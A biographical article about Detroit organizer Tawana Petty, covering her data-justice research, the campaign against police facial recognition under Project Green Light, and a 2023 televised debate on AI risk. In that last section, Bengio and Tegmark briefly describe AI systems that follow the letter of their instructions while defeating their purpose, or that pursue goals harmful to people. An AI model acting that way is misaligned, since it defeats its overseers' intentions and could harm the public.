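# Tawana Petty: Detroit organizer, poet and data-justice advocate

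## From poetry and Detroit organizing to research on data

Tawana Petty is a poet and community organizer from Detroit, Michigan. She is best known for campaigning against police use of facial recognition, software that compares an image of a face with a database of photographs to suggest who the person is. She also argues that people should control the data that governments and companies hold about them. She came to both causes through poetry and local fights over water, and her arguments about technology draw heavily on Detroit's recent history.

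### Detroit and its water

Detroit, a majority-Black city, lost jobs and residents for decades as factories closed and white families moved to the suburbs. Freeway construction also destroyed Black neighborhoods. Petty set out a research plan in *Tawana Petty*, a Stanford PACS profile from her 2019–2021 fellowship at the university's Digital Civil Society Lab. She argued there that people who call Detroiters dangerous rarely consider this history or the city's typical income, which was below $27,000 a year. In 2013, Detroit became the largest American city ever to file for bankruptcy.

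The city was also cutting off water to households that had fallen behind on their bills, and Michigan Public (2016) reported that the city stepped up the shutoffs during the bankruptcy. About 27,000 households lost their water in 2014, according to the *Final Water Affordability Report 2026* (2026). United Nations visitors that year called it "contrary to human rights" to disconnect people who could not pay. A family could also lose its house over a water debt. In 2006 the water department had decided to move unpaid bills onto property taxes, and Michigan law allows a county to foreclose after three years of unpaid property tax.

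Petty organized with two groups in this fight, the People's Water Board Coalition and We the People of Detroit. Researchers at We the People of Detroit mapped the shutoffs, published the results as a book in 2016, and taught other residents how to request public records. Their work on water and taxes dealt with a problem that Petty later studied in her research on data. One office used another office's record of a person, in this case an overdue bill, as grounds to act against that person.

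Petty also wrote about internet access in essays for Black Bottom Archives, a publication by and about Black Detroiters. When the company Rocket Fiber was about to bring some of the world's fastest connections to the city's better-off districts, she pointed out that about 40% of Detroit residents had no internet access.

### Poetry and Grace Lee Boggs

Petty was a poet before she was an organizer, and she performs as Honeycomb. In August 2016 she gave a free one-woman show, "Coming Out My Box," at Detroit's Charles H. Wright Museum, with songs, monologue, poems and video (Metro Times, *Tawana 'Honeycomb' Petty performs her one woman show*, 2016). Detroit is Different's interview feature *Tawana Petty talks about the Community's relationship to Police, Police* follows her path from poetry into activism and places her in the tradition of Gloria House, an older Detroit poet and activist. Petty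 had police officers in her family and neighbors whom police had harassed.

Petty grew up in Detroit, a city with a bad reputation. "You were supposed to grow up and get out of here," she said in YES! Magazine's *Poets of Color Pave the Way for the Next Generation* (2020), where she described poetry as a way to push back and to give young people a better picture of themselves. According to her Social Science Research Council profile, a "criminalizing narrative" of Detroit has convinced many people that public safety requires police surveillance technology.

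Petty's main teacher in politics was Grace Lee Boggs, a philosopher and activist who died in October 2015 at 100. Petty studied the history of radical Black movements under her, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *To be Seen and not Watched w/ Tawana Petty*. Boggs, the daughter of Chinese immigrants, had been an activist since 1941 and worked for decades in Detroit with her husband, James Boggs. In These Times' *Grace Lee Boggs* dates the founding of the James and Grace Lee Boggs Center to Nurture Community Leadership to 1995. Petty later joined its board.

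As a young activist, Boggs thought revolution meant oppressed people seizing state power, but she came to see it as a kind of evolution, according to Michigan Public (2015). Detroit's 1967 uprising had much to do with the change. She and her husband, James, insisted on calling it a rebellion, not a riot, but they were disappointed in what followed. AAIHS's *Why We Need James and Grace Lee Boggs Now* explains that, in their view, such rebellions did not turn victims into people able to determine their own lives, so organizers had to start building the society they wanted while resisting the one they had. Boggs and her circle did this through urban gardens, neighborhood peace zones and a school, and called it visionary organizing. Petty's own phrase for opposing a harm while building an alternative to it is "visionary resistance."

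Some on the left saw the idea as a retreat. In the week of Boggs's death, Jared Ball, an interviewer for The Real News Network, asked Petty about critics who thought Boggs had drifted away from Marxism and revolution. Petty answered that racism, capitalism and militarism had taken new forms, and that activists who responded as they had in the 1960s would fail. She cited a question Boggs liked to ask, "What time is it on the clock of the world?" Ball replied that Marxists also claim to read each historical moment afresh, which seems fair. Petty had given a reason to drop old tactics, but she left open whether gardens and schools can influence a city government. The water shutoffs continued, and by 2020 about 140,000 Detroit households had lost their water at some point, according to figures in the *Final Water Affordability Report 2026*.

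Petty was just as impatient with the usual anti-racism training, much of which asks white participants to recognize their privilege, meaning advantages they did nothing to earn. After years of such work, Petty (2018) rejected this approach in *Towards Humanity*, a curriculum of essays, readings, films and discussions. She holds that the story of privilege is false because it is a story about hierarchy, and that organizers who repeat it dehumanize the people involved, herself included. Her reasoning seems to be that telling white people they are privileged still tells them they stand above others, so they join the struggle as benefactors and never ask what racism has done to their own humanity.

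An obvious reply is that white Americans have measurable advantages, in wealth for instance, and a course that stops naming them may help participants forget them. Petty's evidence is her own experience as an organizer. Her claim is largely about how people in a training react to the word, and testing it would require comparing different trainings. She called the new discussion "premature, yet bursting with potential."

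She also helped to found *Riverwise*, a magazine that members of the Boggs Center and former staff of the *Michigan Citizen* newspaper launched in 2017 to report on neighborhood activism. They distributed 10,000 copies a quarter through places like barbershops and coffeehouses, according to ioby's fundraising page *Riverwise Magazine Writer/Artist Sponsorship*. Eric Campbell, who led the fundraising appeal, said in Michigan Public's *Detroit magazine trains citizen journalists to tell stories of neighborhood activism* (2018) that having Detroiters tell their own stories "is the best way to wreck the narrative" about the city.

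### Digital justice and data justice

Petty's work on technology began in two linked organizations. The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition (DDJC) brings together local people and groups who regard communication as a human right. The zine *Opening Data Vol.1* lists the coalition's four principles: access, participation, common ownership and healthy communities. Access here means that everyone can make media and technology as well as consume them. The Detroit Community Technology Project (DCTP), a member of the coalition, builds community internet access and teaches people how to use and run the technology. Together they hold neighborhood fairs called "DiscoTechs," short for "discovering technology," where residents learn about digital tools and data.

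According to Petty's own biography, she convened the coalition from 2016 through 2024. By 2018 she was data justice coordinator at the Detroit Community Technology Project (DCTP), her title in Race Forward's conference biography, *Tawana Petty*. She became director of data justice programming in a leadership change that DCTP announced in summer 2019.

Data justice means fairness in how people are recorded, sorted and treated through data about them. It is broader than privacy. Privacy rules often depend on whether a person agreed to share information, but Petty argues that poor people frequently cannot refuse. McGill University's notice for one of her lectures, *In Pursuit of Data Justice with Tawana Petty (Virtual Event)*, describes communities "forced into data trade-offs" to obtain services and necessities. For example, a mother who needs food aid must hand over her details to get it.

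The two Detroit groups first worked on these questions through open data, the records a city publishes for anyone to use. Detroit opened an online data portal in 2015. According to the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition's *Our work*, the groups asked a broad range of residents how particular data sets might help or harm people. The notes in the coalition's *911 Calls for Service* record the results and give a good idea of how such an exercise runs.

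Participants take one data set, write down their first questions about it, and then list the benefits and harms they see. One of the data sets came from Improve Detroit, an app for reporting potholes, leaks and illegal dumping. Participants first asked how many Detroiters could use the app, and whether people from outside the city could report problems or vote them up the list. The benefits they listed included lower car repair costs and water bills. Another data set listed buildings due for demolition. Participants objected that it did not show which buildings were landmarks or valued by neighbors, and that nobody had a clear way to dispute an entry before the building came down.

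Such a data set can mislead even if every entry is correct. For example, a map of reported potholes depends partly on who has a phone and the time to report them. If the city uses that map to send repair crews, they will reach the streets with the fewest connected residents last.

### Our Data Bodies

The open data work showed the Detroit groups how little they knew about what data did to people, as they explain in the description of a second zine in the Detroit Community Technology Project's *Library*. One result was Our Data Bodies (ODB), a study of how data collection affects residents of poor and marginalized neighborhoods in Detroit, Charlotte and Los Angeles. Five people ran it: Petty in Detroit, Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, Mariella Saba in Los Angeles, and two academics, Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Virginia Eubanks. Their 2018 interim report counts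 three years of work, which puts the start in 2015, but InterAccess' *Terra Firma*, an arts project page, gives 2016. Part of the money came from the Digital Trust Foundation, which, according to LSE's *Our Data Bodies*, Facebook set up after losing a class action lawsuit.

The team used participatory research, in which members of the community under study help to carry out the work. They held long interviews, and they treated people's stories as the data to be analyzed. DCTP's 2019 report on police cameras, by Urban, Yesh-Brochstein and colleagues (2019), *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context*, of which Petty was a co-author, sets out the study's three questions:

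- How do marginalized adults understand what happens to their personal information, from its collection to its analysis?
- Do they see a link between meeting their basic needs and being included in data systems, or being left out of them?
- What do they do, if anything, to protect their privacy and their rights over data?

The second question allows for harm to a person because an agency holds a damaging record about them, or because it holds no record of them at all.

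By 2018 the team had completed nearly 135 interviews. In *Reclaiming our data*, Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018) reported that surveillance and data collection were "deeply connected" to denial of public benefits, insecure housing, lost job opportunities and police scrutiny. Interviewees described giving up personal information to get basic necessities and said it then followed them, even when the record was wrong or concerned something they had since put behind them.

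The team called this a cycle. For example, a man might give his history to a public agency because he needs help. A landlord or employer later sees part of it and turns him down, so he goes back to the agency, which asks for more. Some interviewees had become resigned to this, and others resisted. Many of the stories were about families separated by prison, deportation or foster care.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how people experience a system and can reveal harms that no agency counts, but they are weak evidence of how common those harms are. The team sought out marginalized neighborhoods, so the 135 people it interviewed do not represent the three cities or the country. LSE's description of the project also lists a nationally representative survey, which would be the right way to measure how common the harms are across the country, but the interim findings rest on the interviews.

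It is even harder to establish cause. When someone loses benefits after a data check, an interviewer hears the applicant's account, but would need the agency's files to know whether the data or some other rule decided the case. The interim report also states that data stays with these residents far longer than with more advantaged groups. That may well be true, but the researchers could not establish it from interviews in marginalized neighborhoods alone. They were also organizers, which probably got them franker answers and may have affected which stories they heard.

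The team had wanted from the start to make something residents could use, and in 2018 it produced Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues' (2018) *Digital defense playbook*, a free workbook in English and Spanish. It belongs to the tradition of popular education, in which a group learns by analyzing its own experience. According to Allied Media Projects, the Detroit nonprofit that sponsors DCTP, Lewis began by compiling short tips on data and algorithms from what people in Charlotte had told her. Saba developed a framework called "Power Not Paranoia" with Los Angeles groups that oppose police spying. Petty, Lewis and Gangadharan then brought drafts to a 2017 event, where engineers and academics also took an interest.

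The workbook starts from everyday dealings with the police, the welfare office, hospitals and predatory businesses. It addresses how people can talk about being profiled in ways that ease the strain, and how they can then act together. The worry behind the slogan is valid because a workshop that only teaches people how closely they are tracked may leave them frightened and no better off. Allied Media Projects calls the tools "tried-and-tested," which appears to mean that the team used them with many groups, not that anyone measured what participants did afterwards.

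The finding that most influenced what Petty did next was that people in all three cities said they wanted to be seen but did not want to feel watched. Being seen, in this sense, means that others recognize you as a whole person and respond to what you need, while being watched means that someone, usually a person you cannot question, observes you as a possible suspect. "I mean your face is not even your own anymore," one resident told the interviewers.

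The distinction matters because people can object to surveillance without wanting to be left alone, contrary to a common assumption about privacy. These residents had often received too little of the kind of attention they wanted from government. The Detroit Community Technology Project's work on the 2020 census shows the same concern. In *Data Justice*, the group describes fairs and teach-ins for communities that the census tends to undercount. The organizers answered residents' questions about the risks of taking part and of staying out, and left the decision to them.

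The interviews cannot show how many Detroiters would make the same distinction. A shopkeeper who has been robbed, for example, may feel that a police camera is how the city shows that it sees him. The finding still spread quickly. Brandi Collins-Dexter of the advocacy group Color of Change brought ODB's interim report into the congressional record in early 2019. That same year, *Riverwise* used "Detroiters want to be seen, not watched" as the title of a special issue on Project Green Light, the police camera program then spreading across the city.

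## The campaign against police cameras and facial recognition in Detroit

Project Green Light began on January 1, 2016, at eight gas stations. According to Urban and colleagues, Detroit police had noticed that a quarter of the city's violent crime took place within 500 feet of a gas station. The police offered late-night businesses faster help in exchange for live video. Petty heard about the program while doing research for Our Data Bodies. In *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, a 2024 interview with Wildgen for a national civil rights coalition, she said she had made a mental note to keep an eye on the program, a response she now thought naive. The program had more than 550 sites by June 2019, and WDET's *Justice Department gives Detroit crime reduction programs ‘no effects’ ratings* later reported more than 850.

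### From the camera to the search

A business that joins Project Green Light must buy at least four high-definition cameras, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programs. The business also needs a fast internet connection, bright outdoor lighting, signs and a green light that passing drivers can see. The City of Detroit's *Project Green Light FAQ* puts the price at $4,000 to $6,000 for a business that buys its cameras, plus more than $1,600 a year for video storage. In return, police answer the business's 911 calls ahead of similar calls from elsewhere, though a shooting at another address would still come before a theft at a Green Light store.

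The cameras send live video to the police department's Real Time Crime Center, where officers and civilian analysts monitor it, though they cannot watch everything. Police said in 2018 that staff "virtually patrolled" each site once a day, and the agreement with businesses does not require constant monitoring.

Facial recognition is a separate step from recording. If a camera records a robbery, a detective sends a still image of the robber's face to the Detroit Police Department's Crime Intelligence Unit. Software compares measurements of the face, such as the distance between the eyes, with those in a database of photographs and returns a list of faces ranked by similarity. An examiner then compares the faces by eye. Under the department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), the city's first policy on the technology, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree before the detective gets a name,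 and the detective may treat that name only as a lead.

### The June 2019 report

Most Detroiters knew little about the city's police facial recognition system when Petty and three co-researchers published their report on Project Green Light in June 2019. The researchers had reviewed the city's contract with DataWorks Plus, a software company, along with draft police rules and minutes of public meetings. They found that the city had signed the three-year contract, worth just over $1.04 million, in late 2017. The city had asked for a system that could search faces in at least 100 live video feeds at once and that officers could use on their phones. The product could also alert police when a person on a watchlist came into view.

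According to the company, the photo database in 2017 held 8 million criminal photographs and 32 million from driver's licenses and state identity cards, so it included almost every Michigan resident, arrested or not. Police later stressed that their own searches used only mug shots, but their rules let them ask the state police to search the wider collection.

The report also listed objections to the rules that the police had drafted:

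- Police could use facial recognition for "other types of inquiries" besides criminal investigations.
- With approval from police officials, they could use it to monitor protests and other activity that the First Amendment protects.
- A private company could submit a face for a search once it had filed an incident report.
- The rules barred immigration enforcement by Detroit police but did not stop the Department of Homeland Security from obtaining footage.
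- The person in charge of the program would also handle complaints of bias against it.

### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The city said the cameras worked, and its FAQ reported that violent crime had fallen by 48% at the first eight sites and by 23% at all sites, compared with 2015. Urban and colleagues replied that nobody had compared these sites with similar places outside the program, and that crime in Detroit had been falling since at least 2007. The figures are also hard to interpret because police recruited businesses that had a lot of crime, and a place chosen after an unusually bad year will often improve whatever anyone does. The first eight sites also got more police attention than 550 sites could each receive.

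Two later studies, both led by the criminologist Giovanni Circo, made the missing comparison between participants and nonparticipants. In the first, published in 2021, Circo and Edmund McGarrell matched 87 participating businesses with 201 others that had similar crime records and neighborhoods, and followed them for a year after the program started. The second, from 2023, compared 560 addresses that joined between 2017 and 2019 with 1,172 that had not. CrimeSolutions reports that the two studies together found no statistically significant effect on violent crime or on disorder offenses such as public drunkenness.

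The results for property crime were better. CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile*, an earlier version of the rating, reported a significant fall after one year, and FOX 2 Detroit's *‘No effect’* puts the fall at 27%. CrimeSolutions' reviewers now consider the evidence on property crime too limited to rate. Moussa Bazzi, a gas station owner who joined in 2016, told FOX 2 that smash-and-grab thefts had stopped once the green light went up.

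The best evidence for the cameras is about solving crimes. In *Project Greenlight Detroit*, an evaluation for Michigan State University, Circo, Rogers and colleagues (2020) found that police made arrests in 38% of carjackings at Green Light sites, against 19% elsewhere. Arrest rates for robberies and nonfatal shootings also rose. Carjackings at the sites fell by 46% from 2017 to 2019, about twice the decline at other locations, even though the number of sites was growing. The evaluators concluded that the program had contributed to the decline, but McGarrell told Gov1's *Study* that their work was not a conclusive "thumbs up or thumbs down."

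The same evaluation found more property and disorder crime at Green Light sites. Its researchers attributed this to owners reporting more, but the 2021 study gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In the program's first year, calls from the public stayed about the same at participating and comparison businesses, while calls initiated by officers rose only at the participating ones. Some of the extra recorded crime may therefore reflect extra policing.

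The evaluators also took the program's growth as a sign of success, since owners pay to join. But owners were paying for priority on 911 calls as well as cameras, and in 2018 Mayor Mike Duggan announced plans to require late-night shops to join.

### Surveillance and safety

Petty's case against the program went beyond crime figures. In 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis, she published an essay in *Wired* that called on Detroit to end the program and the facial recognition contract. In *Why Detroit Must Ban Facial Recognition*, she wrote that "for Black people, surveillance ain't safety." She compared living in the city to standing in a permanent police lineup, and traced modern surveillance to the branding of enslaved people and the 18th-century lantern laws that made them carry a light after dark.

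She also had a recent example of police using a crime program for a new purpose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they used Green Light cameras to ticket people who broke shelter-in-place orders, an offense punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in jail. Nearly half of Detroiters had lost their jobs at the time. Petty wanted the city to spend its surveillance money on the conditions that lead to crime, such as poverty and unaffordable water.

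Petty's claim that the cameras had little or no effect on crime has held up fairly well for violent crime. The evidence she offered, that homicides and shootings had "remained high" since 2016, was weaker. In the Michigan State figures, fatal and nonfatal shootings together fell from 1,280 in 2015 to 995 in 2019. The decline had begun years before the program, so it is also poor evidence that the cameras reduced shootings.

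Petty suggested better street lighting as a cheaper alternative. CrimeSolutions rates both lighting and public cameras in general as "promising" for crime overall but ineffective against violent offenses. Lighting has the advantage of being unable to identify anyone, but a city worried about shootings would need something else as well.

Riverwise's *Special Surveillance Issue* (2019), which Petty helped edit, gave more space to what residents could do themselves. In "Green Chairs, Not Green Lights," Myrtle Thompson-Curtis, who co-directs an urban farm on Detroit's east side, described giving her neighbors green chairs that July and asking them to sit on their porches and look out for one another. The idea came from Milwaukee, where around 1980 young Black residents recalled how older people had watched over them when they were children.

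Organizers had already tried a version in St. Clair Shores, a Detroit suburb, in the early 2000s. Older white residents were upset at seeing Black teenagers walk through the neighborhood to school. Students went door to door with chairs and asked the residents to sit outside at those hours. Thompson-Curtis writes that the tension gave way to concern for one another.

The plan could have gone wrong, since suspicious people on porches can be a form of surveillance too. It seems to have helped that the teenagers had met the people watching them and had asked them to watch. The chairs illustrate the difference between being seen and being watched, but they are weaker evidence of a way to cut crime. They would be little use at a gas station late at night, and nobody has measured their effect.

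*Shifting from Surveillance-as-Safety to Safety-through-Noticing* (Lu, Sannon and colleagues, 2023) examines what safety means to east side residents. The researchers asked 11 middle-aged and older Black Detroiters to photograph how they kept safe over three weeks. The participants relied on "everyday noticing," the researchers' term for attention to the people, animals and places around them. This fits Petty's view that safety involves much more than catching criminals, though 11 people are too few to represent the city.

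Other residents wanted the cameras. Several hundred people attended a June 2019 meeting of the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department. Some said they would accept almost anything that made them feel more secure, and one woman asked why anyone doing nothing wrong should worry. Shea Howell, a *Riverwise* editor, wrote that supporters of surveillance were manipulating people's fears. That description is unfair to residents who have been robbed and have thought about the trade-off.

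Eric Williams, a lawyer at the Detroit Justice Center, gave a better answer in the same issue. His former research assistant had been murdered at a place full of cameras, and the police had made no arrest. He pointed out that Americans forbid officers from breaking into homes without warrants, even though allowing it might reduce crime too.

### Wrong matches and accurate tracking

Petty argues that facial recognition software makes more mistakes with Black faces. She also argues that even software that made no mistakes would give the police too much power, a separate objection that needs different evidence.

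Her essay cites Detroit police chief James Craig's admission that the facial recognition software was wrong up to 96% of the time. That figure is easy to misread because a search returns a list of possible matches. A list of 25 different people contains at least 24 wrong ones, or 96%, even when the right person is at the top. Craig seems to have meant that the software could not identify people on its own. He told visitors to the crime center that if police relied on the computer alone, they would "probably have 100 percent mismatches."

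Detectives have believed wrong names suggested by facial recognition software, leading to at least three lawsuits in Detroit. Software matched Robert Williams to a man who had stolen from a Shinola store in 2018. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that police then showed six photographs to a store employee who had seen the surveillance video but not the theft, and that the employee picked Williams. Officers arrested him in front of his wife and children in January 2020 (Lin, *Detroit Police Department agrees to limit facial recognition tech*) and held him for more than 30 hours. Police also wrongly accused Michael Oliver, though they should have known from his tattooed arms that he was the wrong man.

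In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. They held her for 11 hours, and she was not cleared until a month later. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the department defended its facial recognition software and blamed the photo lineup that followed the match.

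The lineup was certainly a problem, and the facial recognition software had made it less reliable. The software finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness who is shown one of those people in a lineup may well choose the same face and repeat the software's mistake.

All three of these people are Black, but that alone doesn't show that the software is biased. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), 97 of the 102 faces that police searched for in 2023 were Black, as were 25 of 27 in 2024. With so few searches for white suspects, wrong matches would fall almost entirely on Black residents even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Petty is right that Black Detroiters bear the risk of wrong matches, but Detroit's cases don't show how much of that is due to the software's errors and how much to police decisions about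 whom to search for.

*Riverwise* cited laboratory evidence of bias, including "Gender Shades," a study by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini that found large racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of commercial face software. That software classified a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from finding one face among millions.

Petty told Wildgen in 2024 that Detroit had nearly half of the country's known misidentification cases. That was about right then. A letter from the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, listed six lawsuits nationwide, three of them from Detroit. By 2026 the national ACLU knew of at least 14 wrongful arrests, so Detroit's three were closer to a fifth.

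The police defend facial recognition as one of several tools for identifying violent suspects. At the 2019 meeting, they compared it to fingerprints and DNA. The state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Detroit's department stresses that a match is only a lead. The ACLU of Maryland replies that in most known wrongful arrests, police had received that warning and made the arrest anyway.

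The objection to accurate tracking is harder to answer with better software. The *Riverwise* editorial argued that "even if they were to 'fix' the algorithms," the technology would still work against residents. The magazine reprinted findings by Clare Garvie and Laura Moy of Georgetown Law, who counted 11 churches and at least 15 clinics among the Green Light sites in April 2019. Some of the clinics treated addiction or provided reproductive care. A flawless system that searched live video could record who visited them.

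Eric Williams added that people tolerate cameras because they assume nobody has time to go through all the footage, but that software removes that limit. Detroit police answer that their rules prohibit live facial recognition and any use of facial recognition to surveil the public. Those rules are a substantial protection, but they could be changed.

Police can also track people without facial recognition. By April 2025, Detroit had 566 license plate readers on streets, freeways and trailers, and 55 more on vehicles. Officers can use them to trace where a car went before and after a crime. Petty mentioned a resident whose car the police had impounded for three weeks because of plate reader data, and said the city was "far more surveilled" than when she began. The readers have become controversial too, and in October 2026 CBS News' *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit*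 covered the dispute over one supplier's cameras.

### How the rules changed

The campaign had its first results in 2019. After residents began filling police board meetings that spring, the department dropped drones from its proposal and withdrew the facial recognition part to revise it. Twelve civil rights groups, including Petty's, still opposed the new draft, but the board approved it that September.

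The 2019 policy limited searches to investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and serious home invasion. It prohibited live facial recognition, searches on phones and checks of immigration status, made misuse grounds for dismissal, and required weekly public reports. It dropped the clause about "other types of inquiries" but weakened the protection for protesters by prohibiting only searches based "solely" on a person's views or attendance at a lawful event.

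The board's chair said the policy met many of the public's concerns, according to Security Today's *Board Approves Detroit Police's Limited Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2019). Members of the public could not speak before the vote, and one commissioner, Willie Burton, voted against it.

Petty's larger demands failed. The mayor, the police chief and the county prosecutor all resisted a ban, according to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD’s facial recognition policy*. WCMU's *Use of facial recognition approved by City of Detroit* (2020) reported that in September 2020 the City Council approved a contract to maintain the software, although activists had cited the arrests of Williams and Oliver.

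The theft that led police to Robert Williams would not have qualified for a search under the 2019 policy. Woodruff's case did qualify, but the policy failed to protect her because it required detectives to keep investigating after a match without specifying what evidence they needed for an arrest. In August 2023, while responding to her lawsuit, the Detroit Police Department drafted a revision that added steps for establishing probable cause, according to its *Facial Recognition* (2023).

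The ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic brought Williams's lawsuit, which led to much stricter rules. The settlement is part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match plus a lineup. They need independent evidence against the person before they can hold the lineup, and they may not tell the witness that software produced the lead.

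Each report to a detective must describe flaws in the image and warn that any match will be false if the real suspect is not in the database. The city may not weaken these protections before June 2028, and the court can enforce them.

Facial recognition searches have since fallen from 102 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department told BridgeDetroit that the settlement's rules had led to the decrease, although the 2023 revision and Woodruff's lawsuit may have started it. The department says it has spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, but it can still get searches through the state police. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) recorded no violations that year as of February.

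The settlement also required an audit of arrests from 2017 to August 2023 that followed a facial recognition match. The department confirmed in 2026 that it had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary. It also said it had no figures on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how many crimes the software helped solve or whether there were more cases like Woodruff's.

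### From a ban to a moratorium

In 2024 Petty still wanted a ban on facial recognition, but she told Wildgen she had reluctantly concluded that most majority-Black cities were unlikely to pass one, especially those struggling with crime. Several mostly white cities had passed bans. New Orleans had restricted the technology and then reversed course as, in her view, the sympathy that followed Floyd's murder faded. Jackson, Mississippi, which she described as about half Black, appeared to have kept its ban.

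As a fallback, Petty proposed a moratorium until racial disparities are gone. The Detroit Community Technology Project had already urged Michigan legislators in 2019 to pass both a statewide ban on police use of facial recognition and a five-year moratorium. But if Petty's condition is equal accuracy, a vendor might one day meet it, and police could then resume searches that she would still regard as harmful.

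Her condition was much stricter than that, requiring that discrimination be rooted out of research, design, development and use, including how the police decide whom to search for. In Detroit, where nearly every search is for a Black face, it is hard to see how the police department could meet that standard soon, or who would decide that it had.

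## National advocacy and the debate over AI risk

Petty was working nationally well before she adopted a moratorium as her fallback position. She became National Organizing Director of Data for Black Lives, a network of activists and scientists who want data to improve Black people's lives. She took the job sometime between summer 2019, when she began leading the data justice program in Detroit, and 2021, when her Stanford fellowship ended. According to Stanford PACS, she saw it as an amplified version of her local work. She spoke about police surveillance on national panels and podcasts, and kept going to police board and city council meetings at home.

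Her Stanford profile also lists a national campaign among the products of the fellowship, the open letter "Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline." In the June 2020 letter, a group of researchers called the Coalition for Critical Technology asked the publisher Springer to drop a paper claiming that software could predict from a photograph whether someone would become a criminal. The coalition argued that such software can only learn from records of arrests and convictions, which depend on whom the police stop and the courts punish. Springer said it had already rejected the paper. Petty seems to have been one of many supporters of the letter.

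Petty had a larger part in a proposed city charter that its backers called a "Detroiters Bill of Rights." Michigan's Supreme Court let Detroit vote on the charter, and voters rejected it by about two to one in August 2021.

By June 2023 Petty was director of policy and advocacy at the Algorithmic Justice League. Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist behind "Gender Shades," had founded the league to expose the harms of AI through research and art. An old Data for Black Lives staff page listed Petty as the league's "Director of Community," which may have been an earlier post. She had probably left by March 2024, since a biography published with an interview that month no longer mentioned the league.

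One of the league's campaigns concerned ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities for government agencies, partly with facial recognition. In February 2022, the league and more than 40 other organizations joined a letter led by EPIC (2022), a privacy group, urging agencies to stop requiring such checks for access to benefits. The IRS, the federal tax agency, had just dropped its own plan to use ID.me. The job at the league suited Petty because she had heard about many trade-offs of this kind in the Our Data Bodies interviews. The letter probably predates her time there, but she raised ID.me herself when she appeared on national news in June 2023.

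### Present harms and extinction

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Two days later, Petty discussed it on the daily news program *Democracy Now!*, in a segment titled "Artificial Intelligence 'Godfathers' Call for Regulation." The other guests were Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had signed the statement, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. That March, the institute had called on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

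Bengio said that before ChatGPT he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he now thought it might take only a few years. He argued that the brain is a complicated machine, so people can in principle build one at least as smart, and that computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. He thought AI was dangerous because it is hard to tell a machine what people want. He compared the problem to that of corporations, which are allowed to pursue profit within the law, though some find loopholes or influence the law itself. An AI system might likewise follow the letter of its instructions but defeat their purpose.

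Tegmark pointed out that humans had driven many species extinct without hating them, usually because they wanted the resources. A more intelligent machine with different goals might do the same to people. He wanted companies to prove that high-risk systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must.

Petty, who spoke third, said that women had been warning about AI for years, and named Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and several others. She said the "mostly white men" of the tech industry had not listened to them and were now talking about "futuristic possible risks." Algorithms were already discriminating in medicine, she said, and police were using facial recognition software on protesters and arresting the wrong people.

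Tegmark replied that he strongly supported everything she had said but would not choose between the two kinds of risk. He argued that nobody gives up on preventing cancer because it distracts from preventing strokes, and that infighting would only help the industry's lobbyists. Petty answered that people who work on AI ethics had never been the ones refusing to cooperate. She said Google had fired Gebru for warning about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, before ChatGPT came out. Google says Gebru resigned. Bengio took Petty's criticism personally. He listed his own work on ethics and human rights and called the accusations "just false."

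The guests were closer to agreement on robots. Bengio mentioned reports of military drones with face recognition, which someone could use to kill specific people. Petty said that police in New York and in Ferndale, a Detroit suburb, were getting robot dogs. She said departments with a record of racial bias would use them on neighborhoods they already watched too much. She added that she had not meant to attack either man's work and that she, too, wanted to collaborate. But she proposed collaborating only on present problems, such as deaths caused by biased health algorithms.

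Petty objected to who gets a hearing and which harms governments deal with first. She did not reject the warning about extinction and never said that machines could not escape human control, but she didn't endorse the fear either.

Tegmark's medical comparison is only a partial answer to that, because cancer and stroke researchers do compete for money and attention. A new worry with famous backers could draw both away from an older one. But Petty gave no evidence that this had happened. Her best examples were of companies ignoring warnings in the years before the statement, so the statement can't have caused them to do so.

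Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who had helped write the statement and collect signatures, published a more careful reply that August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They described a health care algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the sickest patients but used past spending to measure need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The other cause is competition, which pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly.

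This works well for errors like that one or for a wrongful arrest, but less well for Petty's objection to accurate surveillance. A camera network that correctly identifies everyone who enters a clinic is doing what its owners intended, so better methods of making AI follow intentions would not help the patients. Some of Brauner and Chan's other proposals would help patients more, especially giving the public a say in which systems get built and how institutions use them. Petty had wanted the public to have that say in Detroit since the first fights over cameras.

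In *On Race, AI, and Representation*, the writer Yasmin Nair blamed the program as well as the men. She estimated that they spoke for about 20 of its 37 minutes and Petty for ten at most. In her view, the hosts had invited Petty to describe how Black people suffer from AI and were unprepared for an analysis of who produces knowledge about it. The men then treated a criticism of their industry as an attack on themselves, and Petty had to spend some of her time reassuring them.

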